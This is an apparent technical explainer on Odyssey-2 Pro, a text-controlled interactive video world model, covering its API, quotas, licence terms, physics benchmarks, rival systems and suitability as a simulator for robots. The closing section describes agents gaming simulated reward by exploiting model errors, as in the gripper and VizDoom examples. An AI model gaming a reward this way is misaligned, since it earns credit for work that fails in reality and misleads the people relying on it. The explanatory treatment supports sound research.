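Odyssey tells developers to start a new stream with the same prompt, "so the visual picks up where it left off". The prompt can carry over the subject and style, but this procedure doesn't transfer the old frames or the KV cache. A new stream from "a close-up portrait of a woman" could show a different woman. If the program sends only the opening prompt, her green paint will probably be gone too. Restarting does clear any accumulated errors, since the new stream has no earlier generated frames to build on.

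Reconnecting leaves a gap of one to two seconds. For displays that must never go blank, Odyssey suggests opening a second connection after about 130 seconds and switching to it when its video is ready. This avoids the gap, but the scene can still change abruptly at the switch, and the method uses two of the customer's session slots at once.

A program could instead save the last frame and use it as the starting image of the next stream. This would probably preserve the woman's appearance, including the paint, but not anything outside the frame or the direction she was moving. It would also carry over any visible damage from the old stream. Odyssey's restart guide doesn't suggest this method.

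In the announcement of Pro, Cameron says the company aims to extend simulations from minutes to hours, days and eventually years. A day at 22 frames per second contains 1.9 million frames. In the toy model, the error after a day would reach 1.9 million times ε with λ = 1, but only 100ε with λ = 0.99. Very long simulations therefore require a model that corrects its own errors and some way to store what the camera no longer shows. Odyssey already supports continuous sessions of up to an hour on one connection, but an hour-long session consists of at least 24 separate streams.

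## Developer access and the alternatives

Odyssey runs Pro on its own servers, and developers reach it through JavaScript and Python libraries. They receive the video it generates but not the model itself. In the launch post, Cameron divides the service into interactive streams, viewable streams and simulations, which differ in who sends the instructions and when the video arrives.

### Three ways to run the model

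An interactive stream takes an opening prompt, an optional picture and a choice of portrait or landscape, with portrait as the default. It then accepts further prompts for as long as it runs. It returns live video over WebRTC, the standard browsers use for video calls. It also sends short status messages, for example when the stream starts or the service has processed an instruction. Odyssey records the stream, and the developer's program can fetch the recording later.

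A viewable stream, which the documentation calls Broadcast, is an interactive stream with an audience. The developer turns on one setting and receives a web address and an access token to share with spectators, who all watch the same video. Odyssey doesn't let spectators send prompts, so a developer who wants them to take part has to build that separately, perhaps by holding a vote every ten seconds and forwarding the winning suggestion. Odyssey leaves coordination and moderation to the developer's application, which has to resolve any conflicting requests. Broadcast is much simpler than Agora-1, the company's multiplayer model, in which several players act in one world.

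A simulation takes a timed script and returns a finished recording. It suits large batches of video and anything planned in advance. Cameron's post also lists "quality settings" and a target length among the inputs, but the documented options include neither, and the length depends on when the script ends the stream. Because a simulation has no playback deadline, the service could run more denoising steps for each frame, but Odyssey hasn't said whether it does.

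### A script with one instruction

In Odyssey's *Simulate API*, a script is a list of entries. Each has a time in milliseconds and an action, which starts a stream, sends an instruction or ends the stream. The portrait example could become a 40-second script with the instruction halfway through:

```
[
  { "timestamp_ms": 0,
    "start": { "prompt": "A close-up portrait of a woman, soft light, steady camera" } },
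  { "timestamp_ms": 20000,
    "interact": { "prompt": "The woman paints her face with green paint" } },
  { "timestamp_ms": 40000,
    "end": {} }
]
```

If simulations run at 22 frames per second, as streams do, the instruction arrives after 440 frames of an 880-frame video. The paint will appear somewhat after the 20-second mark because the model takes time to respond and the woman first has to raise a brush.

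A program that submits the script gets back a job number, the status "pending" and sometimes an estimated waiting time. It then has to check the status at intervals, every five seconds in Odyssey's sample code, until the job finishes or fails. For a completed job, Odyssey returns the number of frames, the duration, and links to an MP4 video, a preview, a thumbnail and a log of events. The links typically expire after an hour.

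This list includes nothing about the scene itself, such as where the brush is or whether the paint reached the woman's face. The documented options also don't include a random seed, a number that would let a developer start two runs from the same noise. To compare two instructions on the same woman, a developer should therefore start both scripts from the same picture. A job can contain several scripts, and each result is labeled with its script's number. A developer could submit the same script 20 times and count how often the paint appears.

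### Connections, streams and quotas

In Odyssey's terms, a connection is an open session between the customer's program and the service, and a stream is a video that the model generates during that session. Opening a connection reserves a server with a GPU, even if no video is running yet. This lets streams start faster, but an idle connection keeps the server from other customers. One connection can carry several streams, one after another, for up to an hour.

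Odyssey recommends keeping the connection open between streams. However, according to its instructions for restarting, the server ends both the stream and the connection when a stream reaches the 150-second limit. To keep the connection open, a program would presumably have to end each stream itself shortly before the limit.

A free account can run up to five streams at once across all its applications and devices, according to Odyssey's *Concurrent Stream Limits*. If a visitor closes a browser tab and the program fails to disconnect, the session can occupy a slot for a few minutes until Odyssey's cleanup removes it, so five such visitors in quick succession would lock out a sixth. Spectators of a viewable stream don't count toward the limit, so a single slot can serve a large audience. A program under the limit can still get an error if no server is free.

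Simulations have their own queue. A customer can have up to ten jobs waiting or in progress, and the service rejects any more until one finishes. Jobs may run in parallel, but Odyssey doesn't guarantee when they start or in what order. It also limits the total hours an account can stream. The developer portal shows streaming and simulation hours separately. The documentation gives no figure for the free allowance.

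### What it costs

Neither the documentation nor the terms include a price for Pro. Harvey wrote at the launch that Odyssey and World Labs had both priced their interfaces for experimentation, and that people could try Pro for free. For paying customers, Odyssey's *API Terms* (2026) refer to an individual order. Odyssey normally bills monthly in advance, expects payment within 30 days of the invoice date and generally gives no refunds. If a customer uses more than the agreed amount, Odyssey can slow or suspend the service, charge extra or ask for a new order.

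An order renews every month unless one side gives 30 days' notice, so in a 30-day month a customer would have to cancel on the first day to avoid paying for the next. The order terms and the master agreement limit price increases to 10 percent a year, but the API licence, which takes precedence over both, lets Odyssey change or introduce fees at any time.

Odyssey offers no support or uptime commitment unless it agrees to one in writing. The API licence lets it withdraw access at any time and for any reason, and limits its liability to $50. A developer could build a kiosk or a game on Pro under these terms, but would need a plan in case the service stops.

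### Content, likenesses and copyright

The API terms date from the day before the launch. They prohibit illegal, fraudulent and harmful content, including hate material, defamation and pornography. They also forbid violating any person's rights, but have no separate rule on likenesses.

Developers may not submit personal data without Odyssey's written permission, and many privacy laws treat a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data. An app that lets users upload a selfie and animate it would therefore probably need permission first, even though starting a stream from a picture is one of the service's main features.

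Odyssey is more explicit about its own consumer app. The *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit content that violates somebody's privacy or right of publicity, which is the right to control the commercial use of one's name and appearance. The *Community Guidelines* also ban impersonation, misleading content and sharing other people's personal information without consent. The minimum age is 13, and Odyssey says it tries to keep the app suitable for families but doesn't guarantee it.

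Odyssey treats the developer as the owner of the prompts and the resulting video, but the video may still infringe someone else's copyright. In its master agreement, Odyssey promises to defend customers against claims that the API infringes intellectual property, except for claims arising from "Customer Data", which the API licence defines to include the generated video. Read literally, the promise would cover a dispute over the software but not one over a video that resembles a film character. Such a dispute is plausible, since Odyssey's own prompting guide uses Mario as an example.

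Odyssey follows the notice procedure of US copyright law for material posted on its services. A person who thinks a removal was wrong can send a counter-notice. Under its *Copyright & Intellectual Property Policy*, Odyssey then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant has gone to court.

Odyssey receives a permanent licence to use customers' prompts and videos to train its models, but customers need its written consent to use the API or its output to train any machine-learning model. The restriction covers more than attempts to copy Pro. An agent's policy is usually a machine-learning model too, so a researcher would need Odyssey's consent to train one inside a stream.

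### Moderation and watermarks

Odyssey requires developers to watch for abuse by their own users, restrict offenders and give people a way to report problems. In the consumer app, Odyssey reserves the right to review and remove content but accepts no duty to do so.

Odyssey documents very little about its filters. The main technical clue is a safety check that stays on when a customer turns off prompt expansion, but Odyssey doesn't explain which requests the check blocks or whether it also examines uploaded pictures and finished frames. A prompt filter alone would miss some problems, because an innocent instruction such as "she takes off her coat" can mean something different when the starting picture shows a real person.

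Odyssey documents no watermark. Its documentation index lists no page on watermarks or moderation, the API terms have no clause on watermarks, and the data returned with a recording has no field for one. The video may still contain an invisible mark, but developers who have to label AI-generated video can't rely on that and should add their own label.

### Whether Pro is still available

Pro was probably still available in December 2026, but the latest good evidence is from October. API Evangelist's *Odyssey*, an independent profile scored on October 17, lists the Odyssey-2 Pro API with all three modes. The profile draws on public documents, so it doesn't prove a new customer could start a stream that day. Odyssey's documentation was still about Pro later that month.

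Odyssey's attention has moved to newer models. It offered Odyssey-2 Max only to selected partners in a private beta, so Pro remained its most advanced openly available general model until October, when it opened a research preview of Odyssey-3 to developers. 송's report on Odyssey's presentation at an Amazon conference in early December is about Odyssey-3, which the company says it has licensed to more than ten robotics and vehicle companies in two months. Odyssey has given no end date for Pro in its documentation, but its terms would allow it to set one at any time.

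*Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026) reports that the preview also lets users move through a scene in first or third person, move the camera independently and trigger events. Odyssey-2 Pro users have only text instructions for all of this. Odyssey-3 comes in a standard version, which balances physical accuracy against cost, and a more accurate version called Odyssey-3 Pro, which is easy to confuse with Odyssey-2 Pro.

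### What a user could choose instead

The table lists Pro and its main alternatives by date. Each row's figures are from its date unless the cell gives another, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

| System | Control | Output | Session length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, Google DeepMind (August 2025) | Movement, plus text for events | Live video, 720p at 24 frames per second | A few minutes | Selected testers |
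| GWM-1, Runway (December 2025) | Camera movement, sound or robot commands, depending on the version | Live video | – | Talking characters on sale in 2026 |
| World API, World Labs (January 21, 2026) | Text, images or video at the start | Persistent 3D scene, ready in about five minutes | No stream to time out | Public interface, paid with credits |
| Odyssey-2 Pro (January 23, 2026) | Text at any time | Live video, 720p at 22 frames per second | 150 seconds per stream (October 2026) | Public interface with a free tier |
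| LingBot-World, Robbyant (January 2026) | Mainly movement | Live video | At least 120 seconds for the Fast version (April 2026) | Downloadable model |
| Project Genie, Google (January 29, 2026) | Keyboard navigation | Live video | 60 seconds | US subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan |
| Odyssey-3 preview (October 2026) | Movement, camera and events | Live video | – | Research preview for developers |

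Google DeepMind showed Genie 3 generating 720p video in real time in August 2025, five months before Pro and at a slightly higher frame rate. Genie 3 could also change a scene on a text instruction, for example by altering the weather, but only a small group of testers could use it.

Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers as Project Genie six days after Pro's release, but left out the text-controlled events. Users could describe a world beforehand and then walk, drive or fly through it for up to a minute. Pro's users couldn't steer with keys, but they could type any instruction while the video ran, and developers could build the service into their own software. In January 2026, Pro stood out more for its open text control and public interface than for its picture quality or speed. Google has since followed Genie 3 with Genie 4, so the figures for Project Genie describe the competition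 at Pro's launch, not Google's current model.

GWM-1 is a family of models. One lets the user move a camera through a scene, another animates a speaking character, and a third predicts the effects of a robot's movements. Each takes a narrower kind of input than Pro, which makes it easier to control precisely. For example, a camera command can specify the angle of a turn, which a typed request to "turn left a little" leaves to the model.

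World Labs' World API instead makes a 3D scene that a user can save, revisit and view from any angle, so the scene doesn't drift and needs no KV cache to store what is behind the camera. World Labs cites Fenestra, which uses the service to turn architects' sketches into spaces that designers and clients can walk through together. Pro would be a poor choice for that, because the building could change whenever the camera turned away. The World API would be equally unsuitable for showing the woman painting her face, because that is an event rather than a place.

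That division had become less clear by the end of the year. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists a new model, Atlas, which the company announced in September 2026 and released on November 12 with tools for developers. A week before the release, World Labs presented Frameboy, a version of Atlas for exploring worlds interactively in real time. Popa reported that AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion.

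Text control like Pro's has also become more common. Reactor's hosted version of LongLive lets developers change the prompt while the video runs. LongLive builds on a much smaller open model than the one Odyssey probably uses, so a developer choosing between them should compare how often each follows instructions, as well as how good the video looks.

LingBot-World, from a robotics company in the Ant Group, is the main alternative for anyone with their own GPUs. Cameron's comparison from April lists its Fast version at "120+ seconds", the same minimum as for Odyssey's models. Someone who downloads it has no stream quota, doesn't depend on a company that could withdraw the service, and can change how the model works. Residual guidance, the correction that helped open models follow new prompts, needs access to the network's predictions, which Odyssey's interface doesn't provide.

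A downloadable version of Pro seems unlikely. In an interview reported by 송, Cameron doubted that open models running on local hardware would become the norm, and compared such systems to working with one arm tied behind your back. This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, where he drew a comparison to developers experimenting with "GPT-2 and the OpenAI API". The API came out in 2020 with the next model, GPT-3. Developers experimented with GPT-2 mostly by downloading it, which they can do with LingBot-World but not with Pro.

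## How well it models physics

In the announcement of Odyssey-2 Max, Cameron argues that a world model has to learn physics. A model that builds each frame on its own earlier frames must avoid drifting or collapsing, and Cameron writes that this requirement "forces the model to internalize how objects move, interact, and change". The argument is about world models in general, so it also applies to Odyssey-2 Pro.

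The argument is partly sound, because training on long rollouts can correct errors that build up, such as a rolling ball that speeds up slightly in every frame. But it also depends on the network avoiding these errors by learning a general law that holds in scenes unlike its training data. The network could instead learn a wrong rule that is just as stable.

Suppose a model has only seen balls that move at speeds between 2.5 and 4. By the law of inertia, the next position of a ball is

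xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vδ,

where v is its speed and δ the time between frames. The rule

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + max(v, 2.5)δ

fits every training video equally well. Given a ball with a speed of 1, it wrongly accelerates the ball to 2.5. From then on the ball moves steadily, and each frame looks like one from the training data. Nothing drifts, so the need for a coherent rollout can't rule out the wrong law.

Text prompts make it even harder to tell what a model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall because it has learned the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt mentioned falling. Similarly, a user who types "the cup falls off the table and shatters" into Pro has already told the model most of what should physically happen.

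### Experiments with simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws or imitate training examples. They used a simple 2D simulator, so they knew the correct outcome of every scene. In the basic scenes, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell in an arc. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million such videos. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and computed the average error in their speed.

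For a ball moving at constant speed, the best-trained model had an error of 0.012 when the test values fell within the training range, close to the 0.010 measured on the simulator's own videos. When sizes or speeds fell outside that range, its error rose to 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

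The errors suggest that the models copied the nearest training example. When the team trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and then gave it a slow ball rolling to the right, the ball sometimes turned around. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square right after the opening frames. This happened in all 1,400 tests of colour against shape.

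Results were much better for new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulator, each scene contained four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. The team kept ten for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Model parameters | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
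|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

This supports part of Odyssey's strategy. A model trained on enough varied video can handle many new scenes if their elements appeared in its training data, and a larger model does this better. Kang and colleagues attribute this ability more to the variety of combinations in the training video than to the amount of video, although both increased together in their experiment.

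The study doesn't test Cameron's argument directly. Its models were bidirectional, had fewer than half a billion parameters and generated one short clip at a time. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without long causal rollouts and compare the two versions on unfamiliar speeds.

Two studies from November 2026 tested models closer to those in use today. *The Flip Test* (2026) tests 11 video models, none of them from Odyssey, on pairs of nearly identical opening frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. For example, a ball might rest just to the left of a ridge in one frame and just to the right in the other. If each frame has two possible outcomes, choosing at random will get both right a quarter of the time, while a model that doesn't respond to the difference and generates the same outcome twice will always fail. On simulated scenes, every model did worse than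 chance. Cosmos3-Super, Nvidia's flagship model for robotics and other physical uses, solved 13.7 percent of the pairs, about the same as the general-purpose Wan 2.2, which solved 14.0 percent.

The other study, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), is more favourable to Odyssey's view. Its experiment used objects that swing when their surroundings shake, and measured their positions in millimetres. A video model trained only to predict pixels learned a fairly complex law of motion, but could not make the object swing when given only a single starting frame. The study also found that a model can reproduce a law and still fail to carry the state of the motion from one stretch of video to the next. For a model that runs for minutes, carrying that state forward matters as much as learning the law.

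### How VBench-2.0 and PAI-Bench score physics

Odyssey supports its claims with two public benchmarks that rely mainly on AI models to judge the videos. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides physics into mechanics, materials, heat and the consistency of objects seen from different angles, with about 70 prompts for each.

For the first three parts, OpenAI's GPT-4o describes in advance what a correct video should show. A smaller vision-language model, LLaVA-Video-7B, then checks whether the video begins in the right state and, if it does, answers a question about the result. Videos that begin in the wrong state don't count, so a video model doesn't lose points for failing to set up a difficult scene. One prompt is for a time-lapse of dry ice "transforming" at −90°C. Dry ice stays solid at that temperature, so the correct video shows a block that keeps its shape.

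The fourth part uses no questions. A program matches small details such as corners between frames and measures how fast the camera moves. The score is

(matched points / 750) × (camera motion / 10),

with each factor capped at 1. A video with 600 matches and a motion value of 10 scores 0.8, while one with the same matches and a value of 5 scores 0.4. The program discards videos that are nearly still. A model can therefore raise its physics score by moving the camera faster, provided that the scene holds together.

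*PVBench* (2026) criticises these physics checks as coarse. Zheng and colleagues found that detailed prompts also help models do well on physics. Three of the four models they tested used a separate program to rewrite the prompts, and those three did relatively well. They conclude that a well-written prompt can lead to a plausible result even if the model hasn't learned the physical law. Odyssey offers prompt expansion but hasn't said whether the tests used it.

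PAI-Bench concentrates on robots, vehicles, factories and other physical settings. *PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,044 real videos, with a caption for each and five or six questions about what a correct version should show. Each video model receives an opening image and the caption. Another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, answers the questions from the generated video, and the score is the share of correct answers. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), the physics category has 107 prompts and nearly 600 questions. Because the captions describe real videos, they may already include the outcome.

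Real videos score 93.1 on physics, which is effectively the top of the scale. The weakest of the study's 15 models scores 80.8, so almost all the results fall within 12 points. The judge also has limits. On a separate, harder set of questions about physics in videos, Qwen3-VL-235B answered 61.9 percent correctly, compared with 95.0 percent for people. *PhysWeep* (2026) found that a vision-language model's plausibility ratings did not track whether the motion in generated videos was physically coherent.

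### Odyssey's results

Odyssey published its scores in April 2026, when it announced Max. The table also includes the scores of PAI-Bench's real videos for comparison. All rows except the first come from PAI-Bench.

| Measure | Odyssey-2 | Odyssey-2 Pro | Odyssey-2 Max | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 physics | 48.58 | 49.67 | 58.52 | – |
| PAI-Bench physics | 89.50 | 91.67 | 93.02 | 93.1 |
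| Subject consistency | 93.40 | 94.67 | 94.15 | 93.3 |
| Background consistency | 92.30 | 95.84 | 94.08 | 94.2 |
| Motion smoothness | 99.40 | 99.50 | 99.10 | 99.1 |
| Image quality | 68.20 | 67.46 | 71.17 | 68.4 |

Pro may well be better at physics than Odyssey-2, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence for it. The VBench-2.0 physics score rose by about one point, and three more correct videos in one of the four parts would be enough to produce that gain. If each prompt gives one right or wrong answer, differences of about four points between two models can easily arise by chance. The 2.17-point gain on PAI-Bench physics corresponds to about a dozen questions. In the launch post, Cameron wrote that Pro improved on Odyssey-2 "across every dimension" and listed better physics and more realistic pixels among the gains, but the image-quality score fell slightly.

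Max's gain of almost nine points on VBench-2.0 is probably not due to chance, but it is hard to interpret because Odyssey hasn't published the scores for the four parts. A rise of 35 points in a single part would account for the whole gain, and the models in the VBench-2.0 paper differ by more than that on the part that rewards camera motion.

Max scores below Pro on motion smoothness and the two consistency measures, although Cameron reports improvements in all three. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that Max is worse, because the consistency measures compare frames with one another, so a video in which little happens scores well. Pro scores higher than real video on all three measures, which may mean that its scenes move too little. Max's scores are all closer to those of real video.

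Odyssey's row for a rival model, Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B, contains an error. It lists 93.50 for physics, 94.80 for subject consistency, 99.10 for background consistency, and 70.00 for both motion smoothness and image quality. No model in the PAI-Bench paper scores below 94 on motion smoothness or above 96 on background consistency. The numbers make sense if they shifted one column to the left, with the last one repeated. In that case, 93.50 is the subject consistency score and the physics score is missing, so the row doesn't show whether the model beats Max on PAI-Bench physics.

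The PAI-Bench paper has no row for the 14B Cosmos model, but it lists the other two Cosmos models in Odyssey's table, with matching numbers. Nvidia's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) gives the 14B model a quality score of 78.1, the average of eight measures. Odyssey leaves out four of these. If the 2B version's values are used for those four, the average is 78.1 with Odyssey's columns shifted back and 75.2 with the columns as printed. The physics comparison between Max and the 14B model is therefore unreliable.

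### The models left out of the comparison

Odyssey excluded bidirectional models from the table because they can't respond to a user in real time, which is reasonable for a comparison of interactive products. But in the caption, Odyssey describes Max as advancing the state of the art compared with "leading world models and bidirectional video models", and the table includes no bidirectional models to support that claim.

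The VBench-2.0 paper contains scores for four bidirectional models, all from 2024. The last column is a plain average of the four parts.

| Model | Mechanics | Materials | Heat | Multi-view consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.6 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 67.1 | 21.8 | 63.2 |
| HunyuanVideo | 76.1 | 64.4 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 60.2 |
| Sora (480p) | 62.2 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 58.2 | 57.2 |

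If Odyssey used the same average, Max's score of 58.52 is higher than only Sora's, and Pro's 49.67 is lower than all four. Differences in prompt rewriting could account for some of the gap. The average can also hide large differences between categories. CogVideoX-1.5 has the best scores for mechanics, materials and heat but by far the worst for multi-view consistency.

Odyssey compares better on PAI-Bench. Max scores just above the best bidirectional model in the paper, a 14B version of Wan 2.2, which scores 92.7 on physics. Pro scores 91.67, above Google's Veo 3 (89.7) and level with Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B (91.7), which is much smaller than most of its competitors. However, real videos score 93.1, so the benchmark can hardly separate the leading models.

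Odyssey says its scores come partly from the two benchmark papers and partly from its own measurements. None of the models in its table appears in the VBench-2.0 paper, so Odyssey probably measured all the VBench-2.0 scores itself, unless some came from a later update to the benchmark. It hasn't published the videos, the exact prompts the models received, or the number of attempts. Both benchmarks normally use short clips, and the four models in the VBench-2.0 paper generated clips of five to ten seconds. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles physics over a rollout of minutes, which is what Cameron's argument is about.

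### Size and training compute

Cameron interprets the results as evidence that the models' physics improves with scale, since Max has about three times Pro's parameters and ten times its training compute. In his talk, as summarised by Air Street Press, Hawke described a jump from one billion to fifteen billion parameters, which is a clue to the models' actual sizes. If fifteen billion refers to Max, the biggest Odyssey-2 model at the time, Pro has about five billion. This is only an estimate, since Hawke may have been describing an internal experiment.

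If the smaller figure refers to Odyssey-2, the scores don't rise smoothly with model size. Going from one to five billion parameters would have added one point on VBench-2.0 physics, and going from five to fifteen billion would have added nine. In that case, something besides parameter count must have made much of the difference. Max also had more training data, and possibly longer training sequences and a different design. Odyssey hasn't published a test that varies these factors one at a time.

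Research on other models gives mixed support to the idea that scaling up improves a model's physics. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, larger models did better on familiar physics and new combinations, but not on speeds outside the training range. *The Flip Test* found negligible gains from larger models, newer designs or extra training on physical tasks. *PhysVid* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that receives additional physical information about individual parts of a video. On the VideoPhy benchmark, it scored about a third higher for physical common sense than the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. Its lead over the Wan models was only 5 to 8 percent on a newer version of the benchmark, so the size of its advantage depends a good deal on the test.

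### Independent tests of interactive models

Two benchmarks from 2026 test the physics of interactive world models. Neither includes an Odyssey model, so the evidence on Pro's physics comes from Odyssey alone.

*WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models in May on the same 158 cases, in which the user moves through a scene over several turns. Models that can only make clips started each new clip from the last frame of the previous one. The physics score is the average of causal fidelity and visual plausibility. To score causal fidelity, a vision-language model checks for effects without causes, objects that vanish and similar errors, and then grades whichever of seven phenomena the scene contains, such as collisions, reflections or smoke. To score visual plausibility, a second model, trained on experts' ratings, checks for distorted shapes and objects that pass through each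 other.

| Model | Control | Causal fidelity | Visual plausibility | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | Text | 83.3 | 60.3 | 71.8 |
| LingBot-World | Camera | 77.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 78.0 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | Text | 74.7 | 60.1 | 67.4 |
| Genie 3 | Actions | 71.7 | 59.7 | 65.7 |
| YUME 1.5 | Text | 72.7 | 57.7 | 65.2 |
| Happy Oyster | Actions | 69.3 | 57.6 | 63.5 |
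| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Actions | 64.7 | 54.0 | 59.4 |

The text-driven models, most of which are general video generators, average 67.0, compared with 64.2 for the models with camera control and 61.7 for those with game-like actions. These scores don't support the idea that the pressure of interactive rollouts is the main source of physical knowledge, since the last two groups should then score higher. However, the models also differ in size and training data, which could affect the comparison. Moving through a scene also causes few collisions or spills, so these cases test only a limited part of physics.

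Across the 20 models, the physics score correlates strongly with video quality (0.84) and hardly at all with accuracy of movement (−0.15). Ying and colleagues conclude that physical plausibility comes from broad training on video. The judges might also give higher physics scores to videos that look good. That possibility matters for Odyssey's results because Max improved on Pro in both image quality and physics.

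*WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem by comparing models with a physics simulation. The researchers built nine scenes in Unity, a widely used game engine, and ran the same actions in Unity and in six world models, including LingBot-World and Google's Project Genie. Unity records every object's position and speed, so the researchers could measure errors in physical terms. Some of them work for Unity, which has an interest in showing what its simulator does better.

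In one scene, a ball has to roll, strike a beam and set off a row of dominoes. A vision-language model judged whether the whole chain of events took place. It accepted 13 of 15 Unity runs but only 3 of 15 from Project Genie. The two rejected Unity runs show that the judge makes some mistakes. Yet the judge could answer 90 percent of the questions about individual stages of Project Genie's videos, such as why the ball begins to move. Each event looked reasonable by itself, but often did not lead to the next.

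For billiards, the average error in momentum and kinetic energy, as a share of the highest value in the Unity run, was 26.8 percent for Project Genie and 23.3 percent for Matrix-Game 2.0, compared with 4.9 percent when the same method was applied to Unity's own videos. On average, the balls still ended up less than a metre from the correct position. In a driving scene, Project Genie made the car turn as instructed but overshot the end point by more than nine metres. Matrix-Game 2.0 left the car parked and moved the camera past it.

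Lighting was also inconsistent. The team estimated the sun's direction from the shadows of different objects in the same scene. Across the six models, the average disagreement between these directions ranged from 59 to 98 degrees, while random directions would differ by 90 on average. Waypoint-1.5 had the smoothest and most stable shadows but the largest disagreement. A viewer could easily miss this because each shadow looks fine on its own.

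The full set of scenes would be difficult to run on Pro because most require precise movement and Pro accepts only text during a stream. The paired frames of *The Flip Test* would suit it better. A developer could start one stream from each picture with the same neutral prompt and see whether the outcomes differ. Prompt expansion would have to be off, since a rewritten prompt might describe an outcome that the model should infer from the picture.

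According to Air Street Press, when someone at the talk asked about the limits of world models' physics, Hawke recommended conventional fluid-dynamics software for a precise account of turbulent flow. Hawke also said a learned simulator does better with crowds, contact and messy textures. The results of Hu and colleagues cast doubt on the claim about contact. In billiards and dominoes, which depend on what happens when objects touch, the models they tested were far less accurate than an ordinary game engine.

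## From interactive video to a simulator for agents and robots

In *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, Cameron calls Odyssey-2 Pro a "nascent world simulator" and gives an example of what a mature one would have to do. Someone starts running a bath, leaves the room and returns several minutes later. To show the bath correctly, the model has to work out how far the water rose while it was out of view. Cameron expects such models to replace many hand-built simulators over time, because people could change one condition and see what follows without writing a new simulator for each kind of scene.

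A generated video of a bath filling only has to look believable to work as entertainment. An engineer who wants to predict when the bath will overflow needs an accurate water level and an estimate of its error.

### What Pro lacks as a simulator

People who test or train agents need four things from a simulator. Actions must have the consequences they would have in reality. A program must be able to read the state of the scene and reset it. Runs must be repeatable, and the developer must know how large the errors are likely to be.

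Waymo (2026) describes a world model for self-driving cars that follows specific driving inputs. Engineers can use it to replay an encounter in which the car yielded and check whether it could safely have driven on. Pro's text instructions are too vague for this. "Brake gently" could mean slowing by 2 metres per second every second or by 4, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would stop in about 48 metres at the first rate and 24 metres at the second. Even if the instruction gave a precise braking rate, there is no public test of whether Pro gets the stopping distance right.

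Odyssey-2 Pro returns only video, so a program has to judge from the picture whether, for example, a car stopped before a crossing. Restarting from a saved frame doesn't fully reset the scene, because the frame doesn't record motion or anything out of view. A conventional simulator stores the position and speed of every object and can reload them exactly.

Odyssey documents no random seed for Pro, so two runs from the same picture can differ by chance, and comparing two versions of a robot's policy takes many runs. Suppose one version succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. With independent runs, a developer needs about 350 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. Now suppose both versions could face the same random events, and the better version alone succeeded in 12 percent of pairs and the worse version alone in 2 percent. About 110 pairs would then be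 enough. At 150 seconds a run, that is 9 hours of video instead of 29.

Pro's benchmark scores can't be used to estimate the likely error either, because they are averages over many kinds of scene. A more useful test gives the model the opening state and the actions from a recording of a real robot, and a program then compares the model's video with the recording. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the results of such a test, the WorldOracle benchmark, on seven world models. On one set of recordings, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm but only 45.4 for the object the arm was handling. Its score for the accuracy of a single camera view was 54.0 over the first thirty seconds and 26.6 over complete sequences. GE-Sim 2.0 fell only from 73.9 to 63.3, so such a large drop isn't inevitable. Pro's users don't have comparable figures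 for it.

### Why errors matter more to an agent

A viewer may not notice a small mistake, and it does no harm if the video still looks good. Training an agent is different because the training program looks for whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that only works because of a mistake. For a policy π, the simulated reward is

J_simulated(π) = J_real(π) + e(π),

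where e is the simulator's error for that policy. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated reward favours policies with a large positive error. For example, take 1,000 policies that all succeed half the time in reality, and a simulator whose estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking policy will appear to succeed about 66 percent of the time, although it is no better than the rest. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it keeps adjusting the policy towards higher simulated reward.

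One WorldOracle case shows an error that an agent could exploit. A real robot arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the world model's video showed the gripper lifting the fruit. O'Shei attributes such errors to training on demonstrations, most of which end in success. A policy trained in this model could learn to close the gripper beside the fruit, which would earn the reward in simulation but fail on a real robot.

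*Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* describes policies learned in world models as often brittle for this reason. Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2018. In their VizDoom experiment, the controller at first learned to move in ways that kept the monsters in the forecasts from firing, but this didn't work in the actual game. They made the forecasts more random to make this trick unreliable.

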